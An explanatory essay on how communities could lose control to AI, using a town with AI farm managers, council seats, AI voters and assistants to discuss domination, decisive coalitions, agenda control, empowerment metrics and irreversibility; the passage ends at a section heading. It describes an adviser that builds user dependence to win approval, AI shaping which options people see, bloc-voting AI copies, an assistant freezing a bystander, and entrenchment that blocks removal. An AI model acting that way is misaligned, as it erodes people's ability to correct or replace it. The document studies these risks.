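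Suppose the like-minded manager always puts the harvest first, and the councillor agrees with this in 95 decisions out of 100. She gets her way in those 95 but in none of the other five, when she would like to leave more water in the river. The obliging manager does what she wants about 95% of the time, whichever side she is on. An observer can tell the two managers apart only by looking at the five decisions in which she favours the river, because the obliging manager will nearly always do what she wants in at least four of them.

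*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) explains why those five cases matter. Pettit holds that a person's preference is decisive between two options only if she would get whichever one she preferred. If getting the option she happens to prefer were enough, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Residents under the like-minded manager could likewise put themselves "in control" by learning to care only about the harvest. They might do so without noticing if the same system also chose what they read.

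The councillor casts no vote under either manager, so Barry's measure gives her zero decisiveness under both. The managers differ in whether she has what Pettit calls decisive preference, as opposed to decisive choice. Under the obliging manager, the result depends on what she wants, even though it doesn't depend on what she does.

Amartya Sen had already argued that this kind of dependence is valuable. In an example Pettit takes from him, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know the patient would have refused it, even though they think withholding it reduces the chances of recovery. The patient does nothing, yet Sen considers the patient's liberty well served. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, sets out the distinction Sen based on this idea. People have *effective power* when others exercise power "in line with what we would have chosen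 and because of it". They have *control*, in Sen's narrower sense, when they make the choices and direct the procedures themselves, whether or not they succeed. We can call this *procedural control* to distinguish it from control as defined earlier.

The like-minded manager gives the residents neither effective power nor procedural control. It does what they would have chosen, but not because they would have chosen it. The obliging manager gives them effective power without procedural control. The replaceable manager gives them effective power over the farm and procedural control over who runs it, but no procedural control over the daily decisions.

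A resident might reply that she doesn't want to direct anything. G. A. Cohen similarly criticized Sen for an "athletic" picture in which a life goes well only if people actively choose most of what is in it. Pettit answers that effective power doesn't require this effort, since others may do all the work as long as the person's preferences guide them. Alkire reports a survey question that helps to distinguish people who willingly delegate a decision from people who are excluded from it. When someone says that she doesn't make a decision, the interviewer asks whether she could if she wanted to. Residents under the replaceable manager could truthfully say yes, given enough support from other residents, while those under the obliging manager could say only that lacking this power has never been a problem.

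### Living on the manager's goodwill

Residents under the obliging manager control the farm, in the sense defined earlier, but only as long as the manager keeps obliging them.

Pettit thinks such an arrangement falls short of freedom. He requires that a person's preference be decisive without depending on anyone's favour, a condition Sen didn't state explicitly. His argument resembles the one about the prisoner. If favour were enough, someone whose master frustrates everything she tries to do could free herself by learning to flatter him, or by becoming less bothered about hiding things from him. Pettit calls living under someone else's power to interfere at will *domination*, even if that person never interferes. Bales's definition, by contrast, depends on whether the power is legitimate.

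Robert Sparrow applies this to AI in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* (2024). Many researchers hope to build a superintelligent AI that reliably cares about people. Sparrow argues that even if this worked, people would be unfree, like well-treated pets, because the AI could still interfere in their lives whenever it chose. The town's obliging manager is far less capable than such an AI, but the residents are in much the same position when it comes to crops and water.

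It is debatable whether a machine can dominate anyone, because domination means living under another's arbitrary will. A river can flood the town, but it has no will. If the manager has none either, the residents are vulnerable to it as they are to the river. But if a company can retrain the manager from its head office, the residents depend on the favour of the company's directors, who do have a will.

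Critics can also object that almost everyone has the power to interfere with someone, since any neighbour could burn down a resident's house. Pettit answers that independence from favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will. Laws and other neighbours make arson difficult and risky, while nothing comparable restrains the obliging manager. Sparrow's argument would be considerably weaker if engineers could show that the manager was unable to stop following the residents' wishes. The residents would then be relying on how it was built and no longer on its goodwill, though they would still need to know that nobody could rebuild it.

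The replaceable manager fits a case that Pettit describes. He says a person's preference can be in control when others act on their own guess about what that person wants and face dismissal if they guess badly. The preference may have no effect most of the time. Nobody intervenes while the results are acceptable, but if they stop being acceptable, people review the arrangement and change it. Pettit calls this *virtual* control and develops the contrast with active control in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*. On this view, a council that has approved every budget for ten years might still be in control.

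Whether the residents control the outcome depends on what would happen if the results became unacceptable to them. They would have to notice, which is difficult if the AI manager writes the reports. Enough of them would have to agree, and the rules on coalitions and agendas affect whether a majority can act. They would also need another manager, or people who remember how to run a farm. If dismissing the manager means losing two harvests, the manager can disregard the residents on anything that matters less to them than two harvests.

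Even a right of dismissal that is reliable and easy to use belongs to the town as a whole. A resident who is always outvoted gets little protection from it, and may depend on the majority's favour as much as she would have depended on the manager's.

### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons produced a different standard, "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it, based on a philosophical theory of moral responsibility. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible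 for its effects.

The like-minded manager fails the tracking condition because it would put the harvest first whatever reasons anyone had for saving the river. The other two can pass, but doing what residents want isn't enough. If most residents wanted to dump slurry upstream of another village, a manager that obliged them would be ignoring a strong moral reason not to. It also matters whose reasons the manager responds to, because a system could meet the condition by faithfully following the reasons of the firm that deployed it, while the residents had no control over it.

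Tracing has little to do with whether residents can dismiss the manager. An engineer in the city may fully understand the obliging manager and accept responsibility for it, while the residents can do nothing about either of them. The town might also have a firm right to replace a manager that nobody understands. Meaningful human control is therefore a good standard for making sure someone answers for what a system does, but it doesn't guarantee that the people affected have power over the results.

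| | Like-minded manager | Obliging manager | Replaceable manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The councillor's success** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Effective power** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Procedural control** | No | No | Only over who manages |
| **Freedom from domination** | No | No | Largely, if dismissal is a realistic option |
| **Tracking** | No | Yes, if it responds to the relevant moral reasons | Yes, if it responds to the relevant moral reasons |
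| **Tracing** | Depends on the people behind it | Depends on the people behind it | Depends on the people behind it |
| **Control, as defined earlier** | No | Yes, while it chooses to oblige | Yes |

### What a mathematical model shows about advice

The managers above make decisions, while the assistant on the residents' phones often only gives advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, examines whether people keep control when they are free to ignore the advice they get. In its introductory example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking them, and a year later he can't find the way by himself. His goals haven't changed, but he has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

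The model represents this habit by a number, ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the adviser says with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Then ε changes:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is how strongly the latest message encourages reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades without encouragement. If η is 0.01 in every round and δ is 0, a person who starts fully independent follows the advice 1% of the time after one round and about 63% of the time after 100 rounds.

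The paper defines a person's power as what she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says, calculated for every set of wants she might have. This closely matches Pettit's two conditions. She can't gain power by wanting something convenient, because the definition covers every possible set of wants, or from the adviser's kindness, because it assumes the worst possible advice. The paper cites Pettit for the point about kindness.

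Its basic result is that a person's power never rises as ε rises, and usually falls. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, which is realistic for a system that can write any text. An adviser with more influence can then imitate one with less by sometimes telling her to do what she would have done anyway, so it can always do at least as much harm. The paper also gives an upper limit on the loss. If each round counts for a tenth less than the one before, the most a person could have at stake is 10 units, and she can lose at most 5 of them by following the advice 5% of the time.

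The paper also shows that whether an adviser gains by encouraging reliance depends on how long its relationship with the user lasts. It assumes that users' approval rewards the adviser, and that people who rely on the adviser more also approve of it more. Messages that build dependence are slightly less useful, so they lower approval at first and raise it later. In the paper's worked example, the user values a hard task and would choose it every time if left alone, but the adviser steers her to an easier one. The adviser's best strategy never includes dependence-building messages if its memory of her resets every 15 rounds, but does if it resets every 16. With the same numbers and no resets, the formulas imply that the adviser would build dependence for 64 rounds and stop once she followed just over 47% of its advice. She could then guarantee herself the hard task only about 53% of the time.

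These results are an argument against checking an adviser only once, before its release. An adviser will always pass a check that no message can shift behaviour by more than ε, because the other 1 − ε of behaviour doesn't respond to messages. But ε can keep growing after the check. The paper proves that no check of this kind can usefully limit the loss if it ignores how long people will use the system. A fixed ceiling on ε does limit how much of her guarantee a person can lose, and frequent resets can remove the adviser's reason to build dependence. Neither restores what she has already lost by following earlier advice, such as a job she turned down.

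These results are mathematical and describe an idealised user and adviser, without data on real people. The model assumes that a person's wants stay fixed and her skills don't fade, although in practice both would probably change. It also leaves out people who draw inferences from advice, such as a driver who is told to turn left, infers that there is traffic ahead and chooses her own route. The paper shows that such a person can guarantee herself at least as much as one who ignores the content of the advice, but leaves open whether her power falls steadily as ε rises.

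The paper's overall index of disempowerment is easy to misread because it is closer to a measure of success than of control. It adds the person's losses from earlier steering to the loss in her guarantee, then subtracts a credit for advice that is better than the worst possible. Because of this credit, a resident who follows excellent advice in everything may show no loss on the index, even though the part that measures her guarantee is as bad as it can be.

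## How can a group lose control while its members keep their votes?

Suppose no resident relies too heavily on her AI assistant. Each checks its advice, overrules it when it is wrong, and can do more with it than she could before. The town could still lose control of its affairs, because collective control depends on how people's choices combine, and a more capable resident may be no better able to change the combined result. In an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that AI has increased his own agency, since he can now write apps and build simulations that he never thought he could. But he also worries that millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could add up to "a situation in which no human is really deciding anything".

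### When every firm automates and every firm loses

Competition can make a group lose control while its members keep their votes, even when no AI takes part in a decision. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that sell to one another's workers. For example, four equal cooperatives in a valley might each pay a worker 100 for a job that a machine could do for 60. If workers spend 80% of their income on the cooperatives' produce, and a worker who loses her job recovers a quarter of her wage from other work or benefits, each layoff reduces the cooperatives' combined sales by 60, or 15 each.

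When one of the four cooperatives replaces a worker, it saves 40, and all four lose 15 in sales, so it gains 25 overall. If all four do it, each gains 25 from its own layoff but loses 45 from the others', and ends up 20 worse off. A cooperative that held back alone would lose the 45 and save nothing. Each cooperative does best by replacing its worker whatever the others do, so a promise to hold back would not change anyone's incentives. A single company that owned all four would keep the workers, because each layoff would lose it 60 in sales and save only 40.

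In this example the managers know exactly what will happen and nobody has restricted their choices, but they lack a shared procedure that binds them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation would work if it equalled the loss each firm imposes on the others, which here is 45 per job. The cooperatives can't levy that tax by themselves, but a government could.

The trap depends on the numbers, since all four cooperatives would profit from switching if a machine saved more than 60 per job. The basic model also fixes wages and assumes that owners spend nothing on the firms' output, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when they relax these assumptions. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would instead automate too little, because each would capture only part of the workers' extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this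 less likely, since workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

Giving everyone a personal AI wouldn't necessarily help. A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that wealthy people could afford smarter, faster and more numerous AIs, and that less cautious people would supervise theirs less. In a free-for-all, those who started out powerful and acted recklessly would gain an advantage. The commenter prefers a kind of giant parliament, run by the government, in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI representative. People could still lose control of this shared procedure.

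### Counting who can decide

*Simple Games* (Shapley, 1954) studies bodies in which every coalition either wins outright or is powerless. The town council is one of these. Any three of its five members can pass a motion, so any three form a decisive coalition. Each trio is also minimal, because it would stop being decisive if anyone left. There are ten such trios, and each councillor belongs to six.

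Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use coalitions like these to track how AI changes a group's decisions. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their term "collective human agency" corresponds to collective control here. They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways people lose out: human disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement and AI agenda control.

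Disenfranchisement means fewer humans have a role in the decision. Suppose AI systems take over council seats one at a time as councillors retire. The residents still vote, but only for the seats that AI systems haven't taken over.

| AI seats | Human seats | All-human trios | All-AI trios | Fewest humans a majority needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
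| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When an AI replaces one of the five human members, only four of the ten all-human trios that could pass a motion remain, even though humans still outnumber the AI four to one. Once AIs hold three seats, they can pass anything they agree on, and the two remaining humans can pass nothing without an AI's support. Passing a motion takes three votes throughout, so the size of the smallest winning coalition alone would not reveal these changes.

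In enfranchisement, AIs join the group that decides. The five human councillors can all keep their seats and votes while the town adds AI seats beside them:

| AI seats added | Votes needed for a majority | Fewest humans a majority needs | Can the humans pass a motion alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 3 | Yes, if three agree |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 2 | Yes, if four agree |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 1 | Only if all five agree |
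| 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 | No |

This time the minimal coalition grows from three members to six, which could be mistaken for a wider spread of power. With four AI seats, the AIs need only one human's vote to win, while the humans must all agree.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. The town could rule, for example, that no motion passes without three human votes. The humans could then block anything they disliked, even with six AIs on the council. But they couldn't pass a motion of their own, such as one for a smaller farm, unless an AI joined them. The veto gives them influence but not control, which requires at least one decisive coalition made up only of humans.

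Vetoes can also stop a group from solving shared problems, a difficulty that predates AI. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) traced the difficulty of restraining nuisances such as water pollution to the weak power of the group as a whole to act. If many members of a council can block each other, the council may be safe from a takeover but still fail to clean up its river.

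The seat counts show what a coalition could do if its members agreed, but not how likely they are to agree. If each of six AIs voted by tossing its own coin, five united humans would win 63 times out of 64, because they need only one AI on their side. If the six are copies of one system and always vote alike, the humans win only when that system agrees with them. The council then in effect has a single member with six votes. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on combining the beliefs of several agents, uses the standard term "dictator" for the sole member of a decisive coalition. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the six AI seats are six voters or one before relying on the seat count.

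The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. In the town before AI, three councillors could settle the budget, the cooperative's members could settle its rules, and each household ran its own kitchen. In the end state, one coalition would settle all of these matters, and what anyone else wanted would make no difference unless that coalition cared about it.

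Taken literally, this description also fits a human autocrat. It even fits a council of five humans that decides everything by unanimous vote, because its only decisive coalition is all five members. A town's closeness to the end state therefore shows how concentrated power has become, but whether humans have lost power also depends on who belongs to the coalition.

### Choosing the order of the votes

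No AI sits on the town's actual council, so agenda control, where AI shapes which options reach the people who decide, is the pathway that fits it best. Suppose a committee of three councillors has a surplus to spend on a new well (A), a clinic (B) or a rebate on water bills (C). They rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Councillor 1** | A | B | C |
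| **Councillor 2** | B | C | A |
| **Councillor 3** | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer the well to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the rebate, and two prefer the rebate to the well. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, a pattern that political scientists call Condorcet's paradox. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the order settles the result:

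| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | **C, the rebate** |
| B against C | B | B against A | **A, the well** |
| C against A | C | C against B | **B, the clinic** |

The option that enters last wins, so a system that schedules the votes can obtain any of the three results without casting a vote or telling a lie.

Councillors who see this coming can vote tactically. If the first vote is between the well and the clinic, Councillor 1 knows that the well would go on to lose to the rebate, which she likes least. She can vote for the clinic instead, and it then beats the rebate. This defeats a system that ordered the votes to produce the rebate on the assumption that councillors would vote honestly. But if the system can predict tactical voting, it can hold the well back for the second vote, and the committee still chooses the rebate.

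The order of the votes doesn't affect the result if one option would beat each of the others in a straight vote and people vote honestly. But the system could still leave that option out. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" in his interview with RAND, because people never learn of the options the AI has excluded. He says he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, since he tends to accept what it gives him. The council could likewise list what it might do with the surplus before reading the system's draft. It would then notice if the draft left out the clinic, but not if it left out an idea that no councillor had thought of.

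Governments already use AI at this stage of decisions. The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group, reports that AI tools sort public comments on rules that US agencies propose into categories. If officials read only the categories, they might never see an objection that the software misfiled. The group criticises the Trump administration's AI policy, and its examples show that agencies have delegated the sorting, but not that the sorting has changed a rule.

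### Power that the rules do not show

While the system arranges the committee's votes, any two of the three councillors can still carry any motion that comes before them, so counting decisive coalitions by voting rights would not reveal any loss of control. The main objection to such counts is that they measure the power that rules give people, while much of the power in real institutions is informal.

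The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers' decisions, applies this distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval. The town's system does both when it drafts the budget.

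Formal counts can also overstate the power of AI. If one company supplies all six AI councillors and can retrain them whenever it likes, its directors may control those votes. In that case the residents have still lost control, but to other people. Coleman accepted that analysing the power given by the rules is no basis for predicting behaviour, but still thought it a useful input.

Moon and Boudreaux's approach partly meets the objection because it includes agenda control. They also recommend testing whether AI systems influence outcomes or shape the alternatives that reach people. One could go further and call a coalition decisive only if, in practice, the outcome would follow whatever its members agreed to want. That would expose both the company behind the AI councillors and the system behind the budget. But nobody could then identify the decisive coalitions from the town's charter or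 from ten years of approved budgets.

Counting seats therefore takes little effort and catches some losses early, but a good result doesn't prove that people are in control. This method is also hard to apply to the four cooperatives, because no body votes on how much the valley automates.

### What would make the loss permanent

A town that has handed over decisions may be able to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and will never again have a realistic way to regain it. Dependence and temporary delegation are not enough. Boudreaux gives RAND three reasons people might be unable to reverse the end state: the AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

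Even before AIs control ordinary decisions, the humans may need their consent to abolish AI seats. Suppose the council can abolish those seats by a simple majority. With four AI seats, the five humans can still do it if they all agree, but with five they are one vote short. If abolishing seats takes two-thirds of the council, the humans lose that power when the third AI joins, because six of the eight members must agree. They can still pass a budget on their own then, by five votes to three, so they may not notice what they have lost. As a protection, the AI seats could expire every year unless a majority of the humans renewed them, which would let the humans remove the AIs by doing nothing. A national parliament or a court might also be able to step in, if AIs did not control those too.

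Lost skills are a different obstacle. The council might vote to dismiss the system and then find that nobody can run the pumps. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* reports that some researchers fear people will become thoughtless "approvers", and a councillor who has only ever approved budgets may not know how to write one. The town could regain the skills by hiring an engineer from elsewhere or training its own, unless every other town had lost them too. But if training takes two years and the reservoir holds three weeks of water, the council will have to keep the system running while people learn.

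Removing the system does more damage as more of the town's affairs pass through it. Replacing it in the packing plant alone would mean one bad season, but replacing it in the plant, the waterworks and the accounts at once could stop all three. Competition from rivals that kept their AI would add to the damage. Severe damage doesn't make the loss permanent by the strict standard, because people can decide to accept the damage. But they may put off removing the system for so long that the skills disappear too.

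Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and maintain the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation needed to do so. The town could run the waterworks without the system for one week each year and have the councillors draft one part of the budget themselves. If the pumps stopped on the second day, the residents would learn that their right to dismiss the system was harder to use than they had thought, at a time when they could still switch it back on.

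## Does human influence shrink when AI agents multiply?

Six AI councillors were enough to outvote the five humans. AI agents could also become ordinary voters, buyers, litigants and landowners, and copying one costs far less than raising a child. As they multiply, people's share of almost everything will fall. If residents make 1,000 purchases a day at the town market and AI agents start making another 9,000, the residents' share of purchases drops from 100% to 10%, even if every resident still gets exactly what she wants.

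That drop appears in a relative measure of influence, which gives a person's share of the total or her standing against others. An absolute measure gives what she can bring about, without comparing her with anyone. Voting researchers use both. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* lists assessing voters' relative power and maximising average voting power among the field's goals. These goals differ because halving every voter's power would lower the average but leave their relative power unchanged.

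### A referendum with 99,000 AI voters

Suppose the town holds a referendum on a new dam. At first only the 1,001 residents vote. They vote independently, and each is as likely to choose yes as no. One resident's vote decides the result if the other 1,000 split evenly. Lionel Penrose showed in 1946 that with n other voters, the probability of this is approximately

√(2 / (π × n))

With 1,000 other voters, the probability that one person's vote decides the result is 0.025, or about one referendum in 40. The probability is this high because independent votes mostly cancel out. Among 1,000 such voters, the gap between yes and no is typically about 32 votes, the square root of 1,000.

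Now the town gives the vote to 99,000 AI agents, which also vote independently and at random. The resident's share of the votes falls a hundredfold, from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 100,001, but her decisiveness falls only tenfold, from 0.025 to 0.0025. This is because the typical gap between the two sides' vote totals grows only tenfold when the number of voters grows a hundredfold.

The residents can regain their lost influence if they meet before the referendum and all promise to vote the way the meeting decides. The yes and no votes of the 99,000 AIs typically differ by about 315, and 1,001 people voting together can overturn any gap of up to 1,000. The residents therefore decide more than 99.8% of referendums with 1% of the electorate. Each resident is decisive at the meeting with probability 0.025, and the meeting nearly always settles the result, so she is about as likely to be decisive as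 she was before the AIs arrived.

Some residents could do even better by forming a bloc without the others. Gelman, a statistician and political scientist, finds that in a simple model a coalition is best for its own members when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or about 440 in this electorate. By the same arithmetic as before, a resident inside a bloc of 440 would have a decisiveness of about 0.032, while one who stayed outside and voted independently would have only about 0.0009. Gelman expects groups to keep forming and leaving coalitions as they struggle over voting power. *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2004) also examines the power of individual bloc members, in an imaginary legislature of 100.

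AIs can form blocs too, and copies of one model might do so without ever agreeing to. They share the same training, so they would probably give similar answers to the same question. This matters far more than how many of them there are:

| How the 99,000 AIs vote | Residents' share of the votes | Referendums that united residents decide |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own fair coin | 1% | More than 99.8% |
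| There are 99 models with 1,000 copies each; copies always agree, and each model tosses a coin | 1% | About 16% |
| Each votes independently, but with a 51% chance of yes | 1% | About 0.1% |
| All of them vote alike | 1% | None |

The third row is the most worrying. A lean of one percentage point is too small to notice in any single AI, but across 99,000 of them it produces an average majority of 1,980 votes, nearly twice the number of residents. The residents' near-total control in the first row therefore depends on the AIs having no shared lean, which is almost certainly unrealistic.

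Correlation doesn't change the residents' share of the votes. But it is unclear, as with the six AI councillors, whether copies that always vote alike count as many voters or one. If they count as one, humans are 1,001 of the 1,002 voters but still decide nothing.

The same problem affects Penrose's square-root law, a well-known rule for fair representation, which holds that each state's voting power in a council should be proportional to the square root of its population. If the town and the 99,000 AIs each sent a delegate to a regional assembly, the AIs' delegate would get about ten times the voting power of the town's under this law. Kirsch (2006), in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, points out that the law assumes voters within each state vote independently, and concentrates on cases where they don't. The votes of an electorate made of copies of one model would be especially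 far from independent.

Residents' votes may not be independent either. If most residents ask the same model how to vote, they will tend to vote with its copies. Like the councillors who became more alike, they would be on the winning side of nearly every vote, but their votes would rarely decide the outcome.

### Counting what a person can bring about

A referendum has two outcomes, but most of what people do has many more. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed an absolute measure for the general case. They define an agent's empowerment as the information-theoretic capacity of its actuation channel, which is the most information that its actions can carry into what it later senses:

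empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

A is the action, S is the later state as the agent senses it, and I is their mutual information, which is how many bits the later state would reveal about which action the agent had taken.

If each action reliably leads to its own outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A resident whose greenhouse can grow any of 8 crops has 3 bits of empowerment. If better equipment lets her grow any of 16, she has 4 bits, whether the AI-run farm next door can grow 20 crops or 20,000.

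Unreliable actions contribute less to empowerment. A grower with two switches that always work has 1 bit of empowerment, but if each switch does the other's job one time in ten, she has only 0.53. If the result is random whichever switch she presses, she has none, even though she sees both outcomes regularly, because the measure excludes luck. She also has to be able to see what she has done, since empowerment covers an agent's ability to sense its control as well as the control itself (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013).

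An absolute measure can still depend on other people and machines. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* models several agents in a shared space and finds that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another whose behaviour is hard to predict. Agents that maximise their empowerment therefore avoid colliding with others. A farmhand crossing a yard full of erratic machines could lose empowerment in the same way, even if no machine is trying to stop him.

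The obvious objection is that a count of outcomes takes no account of what they are worth. Choosing among 16 kinds of lettuce gives a person more bits than choosing among 8 medical treatments. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an alternative based on goals. A goal is any event that a person might want, such as having ripe tomatoes in June. They estimate the probability that she would attain each goal if she had it, allowing for her mistakes, what she knows and what others are likely to do. Then they combine the probabilities:

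power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

If she can be sure of any one of k goals, her power is log₂ k, the same as her empowerment. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit of power, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results at a probability of one half each, gives her 0 bits, because the four squared probabilities add up to 1 and log₂ 1 is 0.

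This comes closer to measuring control than empowerment does, because it depends on what would happen if she wanted each of many different things. But it only partly answers the objection, because it gives every goal the same weight, so 16 lettuces still count for more than 8 treatments. Heitzig and Potham deliberately chose equal weights so that an AI system wouldn't have to guess what people really want.

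Allowing for mistakes also means that more options can leave a person with less power. Suppose she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, 8 options give her about 2.1 bits of power and 19 give her about 2.4, but 100 give her only 1.5 because she picks wrongly so often. An AI that maximised empowerment in Klyubin's sense would offer her as many options as it could.

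### More power and a wider gap

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to have the objective of increasing human power, as measured by their metric. In the 2025 paper, they trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a human's way. They never gave the robot the human's goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move aside.

An AI that serves many people also needs a way to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the metric from axioms and combine individuals' power so that the least powerful count most. Under the weakest setting in the 2025 paper that protects a person's last choice between two options, no gain to one other person who has at least that much choice can make up for losing it. The 2026 paper shows how to strengthen this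 protection. If every resident starts with one such choice and the inequality parameter is set to 10, no gain to the other 1,000 residents can make up for taking away one resident's choice.

The objective limits inequality among people, but it has no term for how powerful the AI becomes. Suppose a resident's power goes from 3 bits to 4 while that of the AI helping her goes from 10 to 20. She can reach twice as many outcomes as before, but the AI can reach about a thousand times as many, so the gap between them widens even as she gains power. Heitzig and Potham recognise this and call it "inadvertent power seeking". In their example, an AI does research and tells a person all its findings, but only the AI can understand some of them. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is also growing.

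The gap matters mostly when she and the AI want different things. If she uses her new abilities to grow better tomatoes, diagnose a rash or write a song, it makes little difference how much more the AI can do. An absolute measure is the right one for anything that nobody else opposes or competes for.

Land is different, because there is a fixed amount of it. Suppose a resident has saved 100 when a field costs 80. Her savings then double, but AI-run firms become ten times richer and bid the price of a field up to 800. She can now buy twice as many clothes if their price hasn't changed, but only a quarter of a field. Lawsuits and elections work similarly, since a better lawyer doesn't help much if your opponent's lawyer has improved more.

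The gap also matters in bargaining, where the cooperative can get a worse deal even though AI has improved its alternative. Say the cooperative and a buyer can make 200 together by trading, and either could make 50 by dealing with someone else. Trading gains them 100, and if they split that equally, each ends up with 100. AI then raises what the cooperative could make elsewhere to 60 and the buyer's figure to 120. Trading now gains them only 20, so the same equal split leaves the cooperative with 70 and the buyer with 130.

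In these cases, a relative loss turns into an absolute one. The resident can no longer buy a field, and a good absolute measure would show this. But measures based on how others are expected to behave would miss a gap in power that nobody has used yet. If the AI could take over her greenhouse at any time but shows no sign of doing so, her power in bits stays the same. Pettit would say that the AI dominates her. The measure of power in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* assumes the worst possible advice and is designed to detect such dangers, but only when they come from advice.

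### Assistants that help one person at another's expense

People can also lose absolute power to an AI that is only trying to help someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for other staff to organise their own work. In the town, one family's assistant might book every early appointment at the clinic without knowing that the neighbours exist.

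Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. An assistant learns by trial and error to help the user. In one version it maximises the user's empowerment, and in the other it works towards the user's inferred goal. The bystander's empowerment plays no part in its training. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment is lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities:

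| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants, most of all when they could freeze the bystander, but the difference for the two weaker ones could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, and freezing is an effective way to stop them. The assistant that maximises empowerment assumes when planning that the bystander moves randomly, so it has less reason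 to stop the bystander.

Some of the harm came from inaction. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it would never help the user. An assistant acting at random might have freed the bystander by accident. It is debatable whether this counts as taking power away, because the bystander would also have stayed trapped with no assistant.

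For this and other reasons, the percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would disempower anyone. The layout generator picks layouts in which the user starts somewhere that boxes can trap it, so space is tight from the beginning. The empowerment estimate covers only the next three steps and assumes that everyone else moves at random. The simulated bystander also can't complain, learn or get an assistant of its own. The experiment does establish that an assistant can reduce a bystander's absolute power without any hostile aim, and that the amount of harm depends on how its developers define helping.

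Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. People who pay for an assistant may not want one that helps them less for a bystander's sake.

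The experiment had one assistant and one bystander. In a town where every adult has an assistant, each resident uses one and is a bystander to a thousand others. Residents could gain a little from their own assistants and still lose overall if the other assistants often compete with them for the same rooms, appointments and buyers. If such competition is rare, everyone could gain. The experiment can't show which outcome is more likely, because that depends on how much of what people want is scarce.

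### What Kulveit and colleagues mean by "relative" and "absolute"

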